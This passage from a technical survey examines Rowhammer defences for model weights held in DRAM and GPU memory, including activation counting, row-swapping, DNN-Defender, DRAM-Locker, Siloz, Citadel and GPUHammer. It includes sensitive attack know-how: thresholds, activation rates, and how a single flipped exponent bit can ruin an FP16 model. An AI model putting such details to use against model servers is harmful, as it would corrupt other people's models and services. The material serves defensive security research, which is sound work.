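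The calculation assumes that the chip always picks the row with the highest count, which the standard does not guarantee. The standard also does not specify what makes a chip raise an alert. A chip cannot search 65,536 counters during a 350-nanosecond pause, so it keeps a short queue of candidates. If the queue drops rows when it is full, an attacker could hammer a dropped row unnoticed. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) concludes that the security of PRAC depends heavily on how manufacturers design this queue. *QPRAC* (2025) uses a priority queue, and *Loaded Dice* (2026) describes QPRAC and MOAT as robust even at hammer thresholds below 100. A module's "PRAC" label is therefore less informative than the details of its implementation, and manufacturers did not publish such details for Target Row Refresh.

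### Slowdown, denial of service and timing leaks

PRAC slows a computer even without an attack, because the chip takes time to update a counter whenever a row closes. *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware* (2025) reports that closing a row takes 20 nanoseconds longer and that the shortest gap between two activations in a bank grows by 4 nanoseconds. The longer closing time delays a program when it needs data from a row other than the open one.

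Taneja and Qureshi put the resulting slowdown at about 8.4%, the same as the measured slowdown from tripling the refresh rate. *CnC-PRAC* (2025) reports averages of up to 10% for designs that keep the counter in the row itself. Chronus moves the counters to a separate part of the chip, which removes most of the delay but can add more than 10% to memory energy use, because every activation then opens a second row. These slowdowns are averages for general programs. Inference should slow down less because it reads long runs of weights in order, so the next value tends to be in a row that is already open, but none of these studies measured it.

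Alerts take up almost no time at today's thresholds. With the alert threshold at 2,900 activations, an attacker hammering one bank needs about 145 microseconds to trigger a pause of 0.35 microseconds, so the pauses take up 0.2% of the time. With the threshold at 60, triggering an alert takes 3 microseconds, and the channel is idle about a tenth of the time. An attacker who hammers several banks can trigger alerts even faster. *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* warns that attackers could use PRAC this way to consume a significant part of the memory's throughput. This would slow a model server's answers, which is far less serious than corrupting its weights.

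Alerts can also leak information. Each one pauses the whole memory channel, so another program on the machine can time its own reads, detect the pause and infer that some row has just reached its limit. If an attacker has already brought that row close to the limit, they can tell from the alert that the victim has opened it. *When Mitigations Backfire* describes attacks that use this timing signal and a defence against them. The leak threatens secrets that determine which memory a program reads, such as some cryptographic keys. A network that reads all its weights in the same order for every token leaks little this way.

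### Tracking rows in the memory controller

The processor can also count activations, so that protection does not depend on the chip's private list of busy rows and can work with modules that have no counters. Graphene, the best-known design, uses the Misra-Gries algorithm to keep a table of the most active rows. For a hammer threshold of 3,000, it acts when a row reaches 1,500 activations, because it clears the table once per refresh window and an attacker could make nearly 1,500 activations both before and after the reset. At most 413 rows can reach 1,500 in a budget of 620,000 activations, so a table with 416 entries per bank cannot miss one. The samplers in DDR4 chips had room for 4 to 28 rows.

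| Hammer threshold | Table entries per bank | Storage per bank |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 623 | 2,258 bytes |
| 3,000 | 416 | 1,560 bytes |
| 4,000 | 312 | 1,170 bytes |

The table needs little storage, but the hardware has to search all of it at every activation, and Taneja and Qureshi say this is the main reason nobody has adopted the design commercially. Hydra, a later design, saves space by counting groups of rows in the processor and keeping individual counters in main memory, which it consults only when a group becomes busy. BlockHammer slows down further activations of any row on course to reach the threshold instead of refreshing victims, so it never needs to know which rows are neighbours. PRAC keeps its counters in the rows, so it needs no separate table, and the controller doesn't need to know which rows are neighbours because the chip's own layout determines which victims to refresh.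 However, PRAC slows down every ordinary program, whereas a tracker in the controller slows them very little.

DDR5 has removed one obstacle to such defences. PARA, which refreshes neighbouring rows at random, depended on knowing the chip's secret layout. With DDR5's directed refresh management, the controller names a busy row and the chip refreshes that row's neighbours. Taneja and Qureshi calculate that, at a hammer threshold of 3,000, PARA should select one activation in 150. Under continuous hammering, this would use 28% of the memory's bandwidth if each bank needed its own commands, and 3.5% if eight banks shared them.

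Microsoft uses a controller defence called Sigries in its production Azure Cobalt 200 processor. Sigries splits each bank into regions and gives each region a small Misra-Gries table, which is large enough for normal programs. If an access pattern overflows the table, that region switches to PARA for several minutes. Taneja and Qureshi argue that switching back is unsafe because a row may already have hundreds of activations when PARA stops, and the table then starts counting from zero. They estimate that an attacker who rotated among the regions could cause a failure in about one second, compared with 13 years for PARA alone. They inferred the table sizes and thresholds, which Microsoft has not published, and their paper also proposes a competing design. Their claim is plausible but still needs a test on the actual processor.

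### Where the counters are today

PRAC has mostly not been implemented yet. *SoK* (2025), a survey of Rowhammer defences, cites a 2023 conference paper on a DDR5 chip with per-row tracking, so manufacturers can build the circuit. But Google wrote after Phoenix that current DDR5 systems support neither PRAC nor any other robust mitigation, and that it expects support in later versions of DDR5 and in LPDDR6, the next generation of phone and laptop memory. Processors also need new features. *Self-Managing DRAM* (2022) notes that PRAC changes the interface between chip and controller more than earlier defences did and still relies on RFM commands, which the three processors in Jattke's tests never sent.

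DDR5 modules already in use will not gain activation counters. Taneja and Qureshi note that large cloud companies have begun to move memory from retired servers into new ones, and they expect today's DDR5 modules to stay in service for more than a decade. An operator who keeps weights on these modules can refresh them more often, which slows the memory, or keep untrusted programs out of the rows next to the weights.

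## DNN-Defender and DRAM-Locker: moving or locking the rows that hold weights

Activation counters treat every row in a chip alike. A defence for weights can be narrower, because the operator knows in advance which data to protect and can estimate which bits would do the most harm if they flipped. One group of hardware researchers has proposed two such designs. DNN-Defender keeps moving the most sensitive weights to new rows inside the memory chip, and DRAM-Locker blocks access to the rows next to sensitive weights. Both papers appeared at chip-design conferences in 2024 and rely entirely on simulation. The designs adapt older general-purpose defences, most of which move the attacker's rows.

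### Moving the attacker's row

A protective refresh restores the victim's charge but leaves the aggressor beside it, which is how Half-Double could turn refreshes into an attack. *Randomized Row-Swap* (Saileshwar, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed moving the aggressor instead. The memory controller tracks busy rows with the same kind of table as Graphene. After every 800 activations of a row, the controller swaps that row's contents with those of a random row in the same bank and records the new location in a second table, which it checks on every memory access. The attacker's program uses the same address, but its activations now disturb a different part of the bank. The controller does not need a record of which rows are neighbours, and the defence does not depend on how far the disturbance reaches.

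The design assumes a hammer threshold of 4,800 activations and swaps a row after one-sixth of that, or 800. An attacker with 1.36 million activations per refresh window can therefore cause at most 1,700 swaps. Each swap moves the aggressor to a random one of 131,072 rows, and flipping a bit requires about six bursts of 800 to land on the same physical row within one window. Saileshwar and colleagues calculated that the defense would hold for several years of continuous attack, with an average slowdown of 0.4%. Saxena, Saileshwar and colleagues (2022), in *AQUA*, put the average time to a successful attack at four years and point out that it shrinks in proportion to the number of machines attacked. Across a thousand servers, an attack would succeed about every day and a half.

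The calculation left out the activations that the swaps themselves cause. A swap has to open the rows it exchanges, so forcing many swaps of one row adds activations at its original location. In *Scalable and Secure Row-Swap*, Woo, Saileshwar and Nair (2022) used this effect to build an attack pattern called Juggernaut, which broke Randomized Row-Swap in about four hours at the threshold of 4,800. Their replacement, Secure Row-Swap, avoids the extra activations, and a scalable version adds attack detection so that it can swap less often. According to *Randomized Line-to-Row Mapping for Low-Overhead Rowhammer Mitigations* (2023), Secure Row-Swap triggers a swap at one-third of the threshold. Woo and colleagues report a slowdown of 0.7% for the scalable version at a threshold of 1,200.

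When a row's activations reach half the threshold, AQUA moves it to a quarantine region that programs cannot address. If the attacker keeps hammering, the row moves again within the region. The region is large enough that no location is used twice in a refresh window, so AQUA does not rely on random locations to hide where a row has gone. At a threshold of 1,000, AQUA uses 23,000 quarantine rows, or 1.1% of a 16 GB memory, and Saxena and colleagues report an average slowdown of 2.1%. They measured 19.8% for Randomized Row-Swap at the same threshold, because it has to swap a row after only 166 activations.

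DNN-Defender and DRAM-Locker both work from the memory controller. *SHADOW* (2023) instead shuffles aggressor rows inside the chip, among the rows of one subarray (a section of a bank, typically 512 rows, with its own amplifiers). It shuffles them in response to refresh management commands, which the processors in Jattke's DDR5 tests never sent.

All these schemes protect every row in memory, whatever it holds. They act mostly during hammering attacks, because ordinary programs seldom bring many rows to the activation limit, at least at current thresholds.

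### DNN-Defender: moving the weights

*DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) moves the victim row instead of the aggressor. Zhou and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows where the sensitive weights are will hammer whichever row now lies beside them, so moving the aggressor achieves nothing. This argument is only partly convincing, because the attacker would have to know the controller's private record of swaps and own the row that landed beside the weights. Saileshwar and colleagues explicitly assumed that an attacker cannot discover the mapping by probing the memory.

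DNN-Defender first needs a list of rows to protect. The defender runs the attacker's gradient search on a copy of the network until accuracy falls to the level of guessing, then restores the flipped bits and searches again, skipping every bit already found. Each round finds more bits, and the rows that hold them become target rows.

To move a target row, the controller uses RowClone, a technique that copies one row to another through the amplifiers they share, without sending the data to the processor. It works only within a subarray. One swap has four steps:

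1. The controller picks a random row in the subarray and copies it to a reserved row.
2. It copies the target row into the random row's place.
3. It copies the random row's data from the reserved row into the target row's old place.
4. It copies a non-target row, one whose weights matter less, into the reserved row. This refreshes the non-target row, which then serves as the "random" row for the next swap.

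The next swap can therefore skip its first step and needs only three copies. At 90 nanoseconds each, that is 270 nanoseconds per swap.

Copying a row opens it, which restores its charge, so an attacker has to start again from zero activations. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker learns the new location at once and follows, so every target row must move again before the attacker can reach the activation threshold. With a threshold of 4,800 activations at 45 nanoseconds each, the deadline is 216 microseconds. A bank could complete 800 swaps in that time if it did nothing else.

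The pessimistic assumption that the attacker always follows a moved row weakens the case for moving it, because the protection then comes from restoring the row's charge. Opening the row in place would do that in about 45 nanoseconds, a sixth of the time a swap takes. Moving the row would still help against an attacker who loses track of it, and it spreads the disturbance from the protective activations over different neighbours. Zhou and colleagues do not compare their swaps with opening the row in place.

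The deadline also depends on which row the weights are moved to. According to *Spatial Variation-Aware Read Disturbance Defenses* (2024), the hammer threshold in real chips varies by about a factor of ten between rows of one subarray. A randomly chosen row may have a much lower threshold than the row the weights left, so the deadline has to be short enough for the weakest row. If the strongest rows were known, a design could put sensitive weights there and move them rarely.

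### What the simulations measured

Zhou and colleagues simulated the circuits and the memory system, then flipped bits in image classifiers in software. They estimate that DNN-Defender adds 0.02% to the chip's area, compared with 0.6% for SHADOW. At a threshold of 4,000, they calculate that an attacker would need about 1,180 days to break DNN-Defender and 894 days to break SHADOW, but they do not show how these times follow from the number of swaps. DNN-Defender's latency was lower than SHADOW's at every threshold they tested.

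DNN-Defender also lists its memory overhead as zero, which is hard to accept. The scheme needs reserved rows, and reserving one row in every 512 would take 64 MB of the assumed 32 GB. The controller also has to track where each moved row is. Randomized Row-Swap and AQUA both need tables for this, and the DNN-Defender estimate includes none.

The main accuracy result is for ResNet-20, whose roughly 270,000 weights were stored as 8-bit integers. Its accuracy before the attack was 91.71%, or 90.18% for the version retrained as a binary network.

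| Protection | Flips attempted | Accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10.90 |
| Retraining as a binary network | 1,150 | 10.00 |
| Randomized Row-Swap | 342 | 75.65 |
| Secure Row-Swap | 378 | 75.92 |
| SHADOW | 985 | 88.80 |
| DNN-Defender | 1,150 | 91.71 |

The result in the last row follows almost entirely from the setup. The defender protected 1,150 bits, the attacker tried to flip those same bits, and the simulation assumed that protected bits do not flip. The number of attempted flips also differs from row to row, so the table is not a fair ranking of the other schemes.

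ResNet-20 is easy to cover because its weights fill only about 66 pages of 4 KB, and so at most 66 rows. Moving the rows that hold 1,150 sensitive bits could well mean moving the whole network, and a language model is too large to protect that way.

### DRAM-Locker: refusing to open the neighbours

Repeatedly moving weights takes time even when nobody is attacking. *DRAM-Locker* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) instead leaves the weights in place and locks the rows next to them. The controller keeps a table of locked row addresses in fast on-chip memory and skips any read or write to an address in the table, so the locked row never opens. DRAM-Locker uses no counters. BlockHammer, which also holds back activations, has to count them first, and Saxena and colleagues put its worst-case slowdown at up to 1,280 times.

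DRAM-Locker locks the rows next to the weights because locking the weights themselves would force the controller to unlock them constantly during inference. Zhou and colleagues add that frequently read rows are in little danger, since every read also refreshes them. That may hold for a small network, but not for a large model. At a threshold of 4,800 activations, an attacker needs only 216 microseconds to reach it, and reading 30 GB of weights within that time would take about 139 terabytes per second, far more than DRAM can deliver.

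Locked rows may hold another program's data, which that program still needs to access. Unlocking a row swaps its contents with those of a free row through a buffer row, again using three copies. The program can then read and write its data normally at the free row's address. After 1,000 read or write instructions, the controller adds the new address to the lock table. An attacker who unlocks a row therefore gets at most 1,000 accesses before it locks again, which is just enough to reach the lowest threshold in the tests.

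DRAM-Locker does not explain how the controller distinguishes a legitimate unlock from a hostile one. Ordinary programs can use the new instructions, and the attacker may well own the data in a locked row. Each unlock also opens that row, which is next to the weights. Juggernaut used a very similar side effect against Randomized Row-Swap, but the DRAM-Locker analysis does not cover this risk.

The simulated attacker can disturb only the two rows directly beside an aggressor, so the simulation does not cover Half-Double. An attacker could hammer a row two away from the weights, and the chip's own Target Row Refresh would then open the locked row in between without the controller detecting it. Operators could add the second neighbours to the lock table too, but this would double the number of entries.

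Zhou and colleagues report that the defense uses 56 KB of on-chip memory and 0.02% of chip area. In their circuit simulation, swaps never failed in ideal chips, but failed in 0.14% of 10,000 trials when component properties varied by up to 10%, and in 9.6% when they varied by up to 20%. Even assuming that one copy in ten fails, they calculate that an attacker would need more than 500 days to have a 1% chance of flipping a chosen bit at a threshold of 1,000.

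DRAM-Locker counts a failed swap only as an opening for the attacker, but a failed copy may also leave wrong data in the row. This matters more for DNN-Defender, which uses the same operation to copy the weights themselves. It moves a target row every 216 microseconds, or about 4,600 times a second. If 0.14% of those moves went wrong, each protected row would have about six errors a second even without an attacker. A working design would need far more reliable copies or a check after each one.

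Neither scheme can run on existing machines. RowClone opens a second row without closing the first, which the DDR4 and DDR5 standards do not support, and both schemes also need new processor instructions. Memory makers, processor makers and the standards body would have to agree on these changes. They have recently agreed on activation counting, which protects all data, not only weights.

### Covering a model with tens of billions of weights

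Zhou and colleagues give the largest number of target rows that DNN-Defender can protect at each threshold, assuming one sensitive bit per row. Their simulated 32 GB memory has just enough room for a model with 30 billion 8-bit weights, which fills about 3.7 million rows of 8 KB. The table gives each limit as a share of those rows.

| Hammer threshold | Rows DNN-Defender can protect | Weights in those rows | Share of the model |
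|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 57 million | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 14,000 | 115 million | 0.4% |
| 4,000 | 28,000 | 229 million | 0.8% |
| 8,000 | 55,000 | 451 million | 1.5% |

These limits are probably generous. With a threshold of 4,000 and a 45-nanosecond activation time, the paper's formula gives 667 swaps per bank before the deadline, or about 10,700 across the 16 banks it assumes, not 28,000. The formula also allows the swaps to take as long as the attack, which leaves little time for reading weights. If swaps took 5% of each bank's time, DNN-Defender could protect 40 rows per bank at a threshold of 4,800. That is 640 rows in all, or about 0.02% of the model. Spreading a bigger model over more memory would not raise the share much, because each added bank would also hold more rows to protect.

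The size of DRAM-Locker's table limits how many rows it can protect. A row address in a 32 GB memory takes 22 bits, so the 56 KB table holds about 20,800 addresses. If the sensitive rows are scattered and each needs two locked neighbours, the table can protect about 10,400 of them, or 0.3% of the model.

Page tables are a better fit for the lock table. Mapping all 32 GB once in 4 KB pages takes 64 MB of page tables, which fill 8,192 rows. Those rows have at most 16,384 neighbours, and the lock table has room for them. But a program can map the same memory many times, creating more page tables than the lock table can guard.

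The lock table could also protect many more weights if they occupied one contiguous block of rows in each bank. The only neighboring rows that could hold another program's data would be those just outside the block, so a few locks per bank would cover the whole model. But an operating system that controls where data go could leave those rows empty and get much the same protection without new hardware.

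### Bits that the ranking leaves out

If less than 1% of a model can be covered, the defence depends on how it ranks the bits. An attacker who knows about DNN-Defender can run the same search, discard the protected bits and look for others, as Yao and colleagues did in their ten rounds on VGG-16. Zhou and colleagues tested this attacker too, and report that each further round finds less damaging bits, so the attacker has to flip more of them. In VGG-11, raising the number of protected bits from 2,000 to 8,000 meant the attacker needed about six times as many additional flips to do the same damage. With 24,000 protected bits, the targeted attack did no better than random flips.

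The paper describes 24,000 bits as about 4% of the model, which cannot be right because VGG-11 would then have only about 75,000 weights at 8 bits each, and it has millions. The true share is much smaller, which makes the result more encouraging. However, the result covers only one classifier with ten classes, and no comparable test exists for a language model.

The ranking also reflects only one kind of attack, which flips bits in the integer weights to increase the error on normal inputs. A backdoor like the one by Tol and colleagues needs bits that leave normal accuracy almost unchanged, so there is no reason to expect them near the top of the list. CoarseHammer attacks a quantized model's few high-precision numbers, which the ranking leaves out. This second gap is easy to close, because the groups of numbers that Abumandour and colleagues attacked are small enough for a defender to protect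 in full without a ranking.

Floating-point weights are harder to protect this way, since nearly half of them were vulnerable to a single flip in most of the classifiers that Hong and colleagues tested. If one weight in a thousand of a large model were that fragile, a typical 8 KB row, which holds 4,096 FP16 weights, would contain about four of them, and nearly every row would need protection. Large language models may well be less fragile than this, but neither the DNN-Defender paper nor the DRAM-Locker paper tested a floating-point network.

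Zhou and colleagues suggest combining their schemes with training methods that make a network less sensitive to flips. Combining the schemes with ECC looks less useful, at least against the attacks they simulate, because those attacks flip isolated bits. SECDED already repairs such flips in every row, including rows not ranked for protection.

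## Siloz: keeping untrusted programs out of neighbouring rows

DNN-Defender and DRAM-Locker assume that an attacker already owns a row near the weights. The operating system, or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), can instead place data so that no untrusted program gets such a row. An attacker can then flip bits only in their own data, however hard they hammer. This isolation needs no new hardware and works at any hammer threshold, but it depends on knowing how far a hammered row can disturb others.

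### Guard rows

The simplest form of isolation leaves an empty guard row between two programs' data, so that any flips land in unused memory. CATT, an early design, put guard rows between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system. This protects the kernel's page tables but not weights, which belong to an ordinary program. ZebRAM protects all of memory by alternating data rows and guard rows, which halves the usable capacity.

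ZebRAM can use the guard rows as slow overflow space, with extra checks to catch flips. *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (Saxena, Wang and Daglis, 2024) reports that programs using this overflow space run about three times slower once they fill 70% of memory. The paper also considers the space unsafe, because reading a page back from it takes only microseconds and activates a guard row. A few thousand activations are now enough to flip bits in the data row beside it.

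A single guard row is enough only if the disturbance stops at the adjacent row, but Half-Double flipped bits two rows away. Placing $g$ guard rows after every data row takes up $g/(g+1)$ of memory, which is 50% for one guard row, 67% for two and 80% for four. *Siloz* (Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues, 2023) reports that modern server modules need four. Guard rows for a contiguous block of weights would take up much less memory, because they are needed only at the block's edges.

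### A group of subarrays for each virtual machine

Siloz is a modified hypervisor that avoids most guard rows by placing virtual machines in different subarrays, the blocks of 512 to 2,048 rows that make up each bank. Earlier tests had found that hammering flips bits only within the aggressor's subarray, so these virtual machines should not be able to flip bits in each other's memory.

Giving each virtual machine a single subarray is impractical, because the memory controller spreads every page over many banks and reads them in parallel. Turning this off slows some programs by more than 18%. Siloz therefore hands out subarray groups, each with one subarray from every bank attached to a processor. The test server had 192 banks per processor and 1,024 rows of 8 KB in each subarray, so a group held

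$$192 \times 1{,}024 \times 8\ \text{KB} = 1.5\ \text{GB}.$$

Each processor's 192 GB of memory is divided into 128 such groups. A virtual machine gets enough groups for its memory when it starts, and no other virtual machine can use them. The hypervisor keeps its own data in separate groups.

Extended page tables need more protection than this, because they map each virtual machine's addresses to real locations in memory and so confine it to its groups. An attacker who flipped a bit in their own machine's tables could reach memory outside those groups. HyperHammer, an attack by Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2025), showed that Rowhammer inside a virtual machine can compromise the hypervisor, though only on a very specific configuration.

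Siloz puts all the extended page tables for a processor into one row per bank and leaves 31 rows around it empty. The tables fit because the hypervisor maps memory in 2 MB pages, so one 4 KB table covers 1 GB, and 192 GB needs only about 200 tables. The 32 reserved rows take up 0.024% of each bank. Loughlin and colleagues also tried refreshing the tables' rows from software every millisecond, but Linux sometimes let more than 32 milliseconds pass between refreshes.

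### What Siloz must know about the memory

Siloz has to calculate which pages belong to which group, so it needs the mapping from physical addresses to banks and rows. On the Intel servers in the study, the firmware fixes this mapping at startup, and existing drivers can use it to translate addresses. Pages of 4 KB and 2 MB always fall within one group, but 1 GB pages often span more than one. Even with groups combined into 3 GB sets, only about a third of the 1 GB address ranges stay inside one set, so the rest of memory has to use smaller pages.

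Siloz also needs to know the size of a subarray, which DDR4 modules do not report. Manufacturers can give this information to large cloud providers. Loughlin and colleagues inferred the size by looking for places where hammering a row failed to flip bits in its neighbour, which they found every 1,024 rows.

The chip's internal layout can differ from the addresses the controller uses. Manufacturers replace faulty rows with spares, and a spare in another subarray would break the isolation. No such case appeared in the tests, and earlier work had observed repairs in only about 0.15% of rows, so Siloz could stop using the affected pages and lose little memory. DDR4 modules also rearrange some row addresses internally. This is harmless when a subarray holds 512, 1,024 or 2,048 rows. For other sizes, Siloz would need guard rows at the group boundaries, which would take up 0.4% to 1.6% of memory.

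### Flips, speed and wasted memory

To test the isolation, Loughlin and colleagues adapted the Blacksmith program to server memory and confined it to one subarray group. They left the server running for 24 hours so that its background scrubbing would find any flips they had missed. Bits flipped in all six memory modules, but only inside the group. In a second test, blocks of rows with Siloz's page-table protection had no flips, while unprotected blocks in the same group did.

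This is direct evidence that the isolation works against a strong attack, though it comes from only one server configuration. The prototype is public. According to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*, reviewers gave it the "available" and "functional" badges, neither of which means that they repeated the measurements.

Siloz had no measurable effect on speed, with average running time and throughput within 0.5% of ordinary Linux across databases, a sorting job and two standard benchmark suites. It changes only where a virtual machine's memory is placed, and each group still spans every bank.

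The main drawback is unused memory. A virtual machine that needs 512 MB still occupies a whole 1.5 GB group. Saxena and colleagues found that Siloz left 33% of a 128 GB server reserved but unused. However, they used their own software imitation of Siloz to separate ordinary programs, many of them small, whereas Loughlin and colleagues designed Siloz for virtual machines of several gigabytes. A model server is closer to those virtual machines. The 30 billion 8-bit weights in the earlier example would fill 19 groups, and rounding up to whole groups wastes less than 1.5 GB per virtual machine.

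### Citadel: smaller regions with guard rows

Citadel, a design by Saxena and colleagues, can separate thousands of programs instead of 128 virtual machines. It replaces Linux's memory allocator with one that reserves memory in chunks of 16 rows across all banks, or 16 MB on their server. The first two rows of a chunk are guard rows, but when a program needs more memory, Citadel tries to give it the next chunk, which then needs no guard rows. Programs smaller than 12 MB share a region where every data row has two guard rows.

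In tests with changing mixes of programs, guard rows took 1.6% of memory and unused reservations another 5.8%, with no loss of speed. A 30 GB block of weights in adjacent chunks would need two guard rows per bank. In the worst case, if no two chunks were adjacent, guard rows would take 12.5% of the reserved memory.

*A Simulation-based Evaluation Framework for Inter-VM RowHammer Mitigation Techniques* (2025) notes that Siloz gives a virtual machine one fixed, contiguous range of physical memory, while a Citadel region can be in several pieces. Citadel can therefore use scattered free memory, but each separate piece needs its own guard rows.

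Saxena and colleagues did not test whether Citadel stops flips. They argue that it must, because hammering a row disturbs only rows at most two away. Loughlin and colleagues allow for disturbance up to four rows away. The number of guard rows in Citadel is adjustable, but using four per chunk would double the worst-case loss of memory capacity to 25%. The prototype leaves out the separate regions that the design requires for individual page tables, although the measurements include their estimated overhead.

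### Disturbance along the columns

*ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) challenges the premise of both designs by showing that activating a row can also disturb cells through the wires that run down the columns. In most modern chips, neighbouring subarrays share half of these wires through the amplifiers between them. Activating a single row can therefore flip bits in up to 3,072 rows, across its own subarray and the ones on either side.

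The effect appeared in DDR4 chips from all three major manufacturers, and it was worse in newer chips. Guard rows a few rows wide cannot contain it. Siloz limits it to the edges of a virtual machine's memory, but the subarray just across an edge may hold someone else's weights.

So far the effect is much slower than Rowhammer. The earliest flips took 63.6 milliseconds, just inside DDR4's 64-millisecond refresh window, and only one of 28 modules had any that early. Yüksel and colleagues took these measurements on a programmable controller with refresh switched off. An ordinary program would have to keep up the attack for almost the entire time between two refreshes of the victim row. Halving the refresh window would stop the flips they saw, but they expect future chips to be more vulnerable.

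Siloz could restore the separation by leaving one group empty between virtual machines. That would cost 1.5 GB per boundary, which is about 1% for a 160 GB virtual machine but 100% for one that occupies a single group. Nobody seems to have tested this. Hardware remedies are also still proposals:

- *ColumnKeeper* (2026) refreshes all rows in the affected subarrays before bits can flip. One version tracks activations, and another triggers the refreshes at random.
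- *CODA* (2026) extends trackers that count activations for each subarray. Each activation must sometimes also count towards the neighbouring subarrays, and CODA reduces this extra counting by a factor of 12 to 1,300, reportedly with no slowdown.

### What isolation does for a model server

If one cloud customer runs a model in main memory and another rents a virtual machine on the same server, Siloz prevents the second from accessing any row near the weights, apart from the column effect. This protects against the DeepHammer and CoarseHammer attacks. It would also protect against the DDR5 attack if someone adapted Siloz to the different address mapping.

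Two customers who run the same public model could save memory by sharing one copy of the weights, but this would break the isolation, because an attacker could then hammer the model by reading it. Citadel's prototype does not allow shared memory. Saxena and colleagues suggest putting shared data in the region with two guard rows per data row, which would triple the memory that the weights occupy.

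Siloz does not protect against hostile code inside the virtual machine that holds the weights. Such code could come from a compromised software package, or from a customer if the service runs customers' programs beside its model. Loughlin and colleagues acknowledge that Siloz may make these attacks slightly easier, because it packs one virtual machine's data into the same subarrays. The operator could move untrusted code into a second virtual machine, or use a design like Citadel to separate programs within one. Code that runs inside the model server's own process is harder to separate. In Citadel's design, a program can request a protected region for particular data, but this requires changes to the program and the kernel, and the prototype does not include the feature.

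Flips that stay in the attacker's own rows can still interrupt service, because some systems restart after an uncorrectable error. The weights would be undamaged, but every customer on the machine would lose service until the restart finished.

The Siloz prototype passes all input and output through the hypervisor, which can limit how fast a virtual machine makes requests. A virtual machine that controlled a network card directly could also use the card to hammer memory, so Siloz would have to restrict the card to that machine's own groups and protect the tables that enforce the restriction.

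### Isolation on graphics cards

Most large models run from GPU memory, where neither Siloz nor Citadel exists. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), who describe an attack on GPU page tables in *GPUBreach*, expect both could work there with support in NVIDIA's driver. The table lists available and proposed ways to keep an attacker's rows away from another customer's weights on a GPU.

| Arrangement | What separates the two customers' data | Tested against Rowhammer? |
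|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing, where customers take turns | Page tables only; both can have data in the same bank | Yes, and the attack on weights succeeded |
| Multi-Process Service, where programs run at the same time | Page tables only | No, but GPUBreach lists its attack as applicable |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Separate memory channels | No |
| Confidential computing | One virtual machine has the whole GPU | No |
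| Siloz or Citadel in the driver | Subarrays or guard rows | No, only proposed |
| New random address mapping for each run | Nothing, but the attacker must repeat the survey | No, only proposed |
| Allocator that delays or randomizes reuse of freed memory | Nothing, but memory massaging becomes harder | No, only proposed |

MIG should be the strongest of these for customers who share a GPU, because separate channels would stop the column effect as well as Rowhammer. In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues expected MIG to block their attack on weights but did not test this.

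Page tables are the main uncertainty, as they were for Siloz. An attacker might corrupt the page tables for their own partition and use them to try to reach another partition. GPUBreach marks its attack on MIG and on confidential computing as "Unknown". According to *PAGE404* (2026), NVIDIA advertises complete isolation between MIG partitions, yet several studies have passed or leaked information between them through shared parts of the GPU. Those studies did not flip bits, so they show only that the partitions share some hardware.

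MIG is also found mostly on data-centre accelerators with stacked memory, and nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on those when Lin, Yan and colleagues wrote. Most of the workstation cards with known bit flips lack MIG, so their owners have to choose between trusting everyone who uses a card and giving each customer a whole one.

NVIDIA's secrecy about its address mapping hinders defenders more than attackers. An operator would need the layout to put guard rows around a model, while an attacker can recover enough of it by timing reads. The attacker can then reuse the result, because large allocations get the same layout on every run. A driver that changed the mapping on each run would force the attacker to repeat the timing, though it might reduce speed. Outsiders might be able to build a prototype of such a driver, since Lin, Yan and colleagues modified NVIDIA's open-source driver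 to find where it puts page tables.

Changing the allocator is easier, but it probably gives weaker protection. The attack on weights relied on a memory manager that immediately gives freed memory to the next program that requests it. Delaying the reuse of freed memory, or handing it out in random order, makes it harder to put a chosen weight on a weak cell. However, an attacker who only wants to ruin an FP16 model just needs a weak cell under the top exponent bit of almost any weight. If the weights fill half of the available memory, random placement would still put weights on a given weak cell about half the time, though the attacker would also need to hold the rows beside it.

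Random placement helps even less when weak cells are common. Lin and colleagues report that the least vulnerable card in the GPUThor study had about 73,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off. That is about 140 in each 2 MB block, the unit NVIDIA's driver usually allocates. If the flips are spread evenly over bit positions and half go from 0 to 1, each block has about four cells that could make an FP16 weight very large, wherever the driver puts the model.

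## GPUHammer: one flipped bit on a graphics card and the cost of switching on ECC

The attacks on weights described so far targeted memory attached to an ordinary processor (CPU). GPUHammer, which Lin and colleagues presented in 2025, produced the first Rowhammer flips on a discrete graphics card, one with its own processor and memory. A single flip in an NVIDIA RTX A6000 cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to about 0.1%, no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes. The team had left error correction off. With it on, the card would have repaired every flip they found, and NVIDIA advised its customers to enable it. Error correction reduces the card's available memory and speed, so many systems run without it.

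### Why graphics memory was hard to hammer

A read from graphics memory takes around 300 nanoseconds, four to five times as long as a read from a CPU's memory. A program that waits for each read before sending the next makes only about 100,000 activations in 32 milliseconds. An attacker also has to spread these over many rows to get past Target Row Refresh. With 20 rows, each gets about 5,000 activations, which is below the hammer threshold of 10,000 to 20,000 that earlier measurements mostly found on other recent memory.

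Lin and colleagues closed this gap by using the GPU's parallelism. While one thread waits for its data, others send their requests, so the memory always has another row to open. This raised the rate to about 620,000 activations in 32 milliseconds, close to the limit of about 700,000 set by the row cycle time.

The other obstacle was the memory's secret layout. The team mapped each bank in about four hours by timing reads across 47 of the card's 48 GB. Each bank holds 65,536 rows of 2 KB, or 128 MB. The layout stayed the same after restarts, so an attacker has to map a card only once.

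### Eight flips in four banks

The team hammered four banks of the A6000 for about 30 hours each and found eight weak cells, all in different rows.

| Bank | Flips | Direction | Activations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 to 0 | 12,000–13,000 |
| B | 3 | two from 0 to 1, one from 1 to 0 | 12,300 for the first two, 15,900 for the other |
| C | 1 | 0 to 1 | 15,000–16,000 |
| D | 3 | 0 to 1 | 15,000–16,000 |

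This is about 16 flips per gigabyte, compared with 56 for the most resistant DDR4 module in the Blacksmith tests. The A6000 has 384 banks, so if the other 380 resemble these four, the whole card has roughly 770 cells that the attack can flip. An attacker hammering one bank at a time would need 480 days to find them all.

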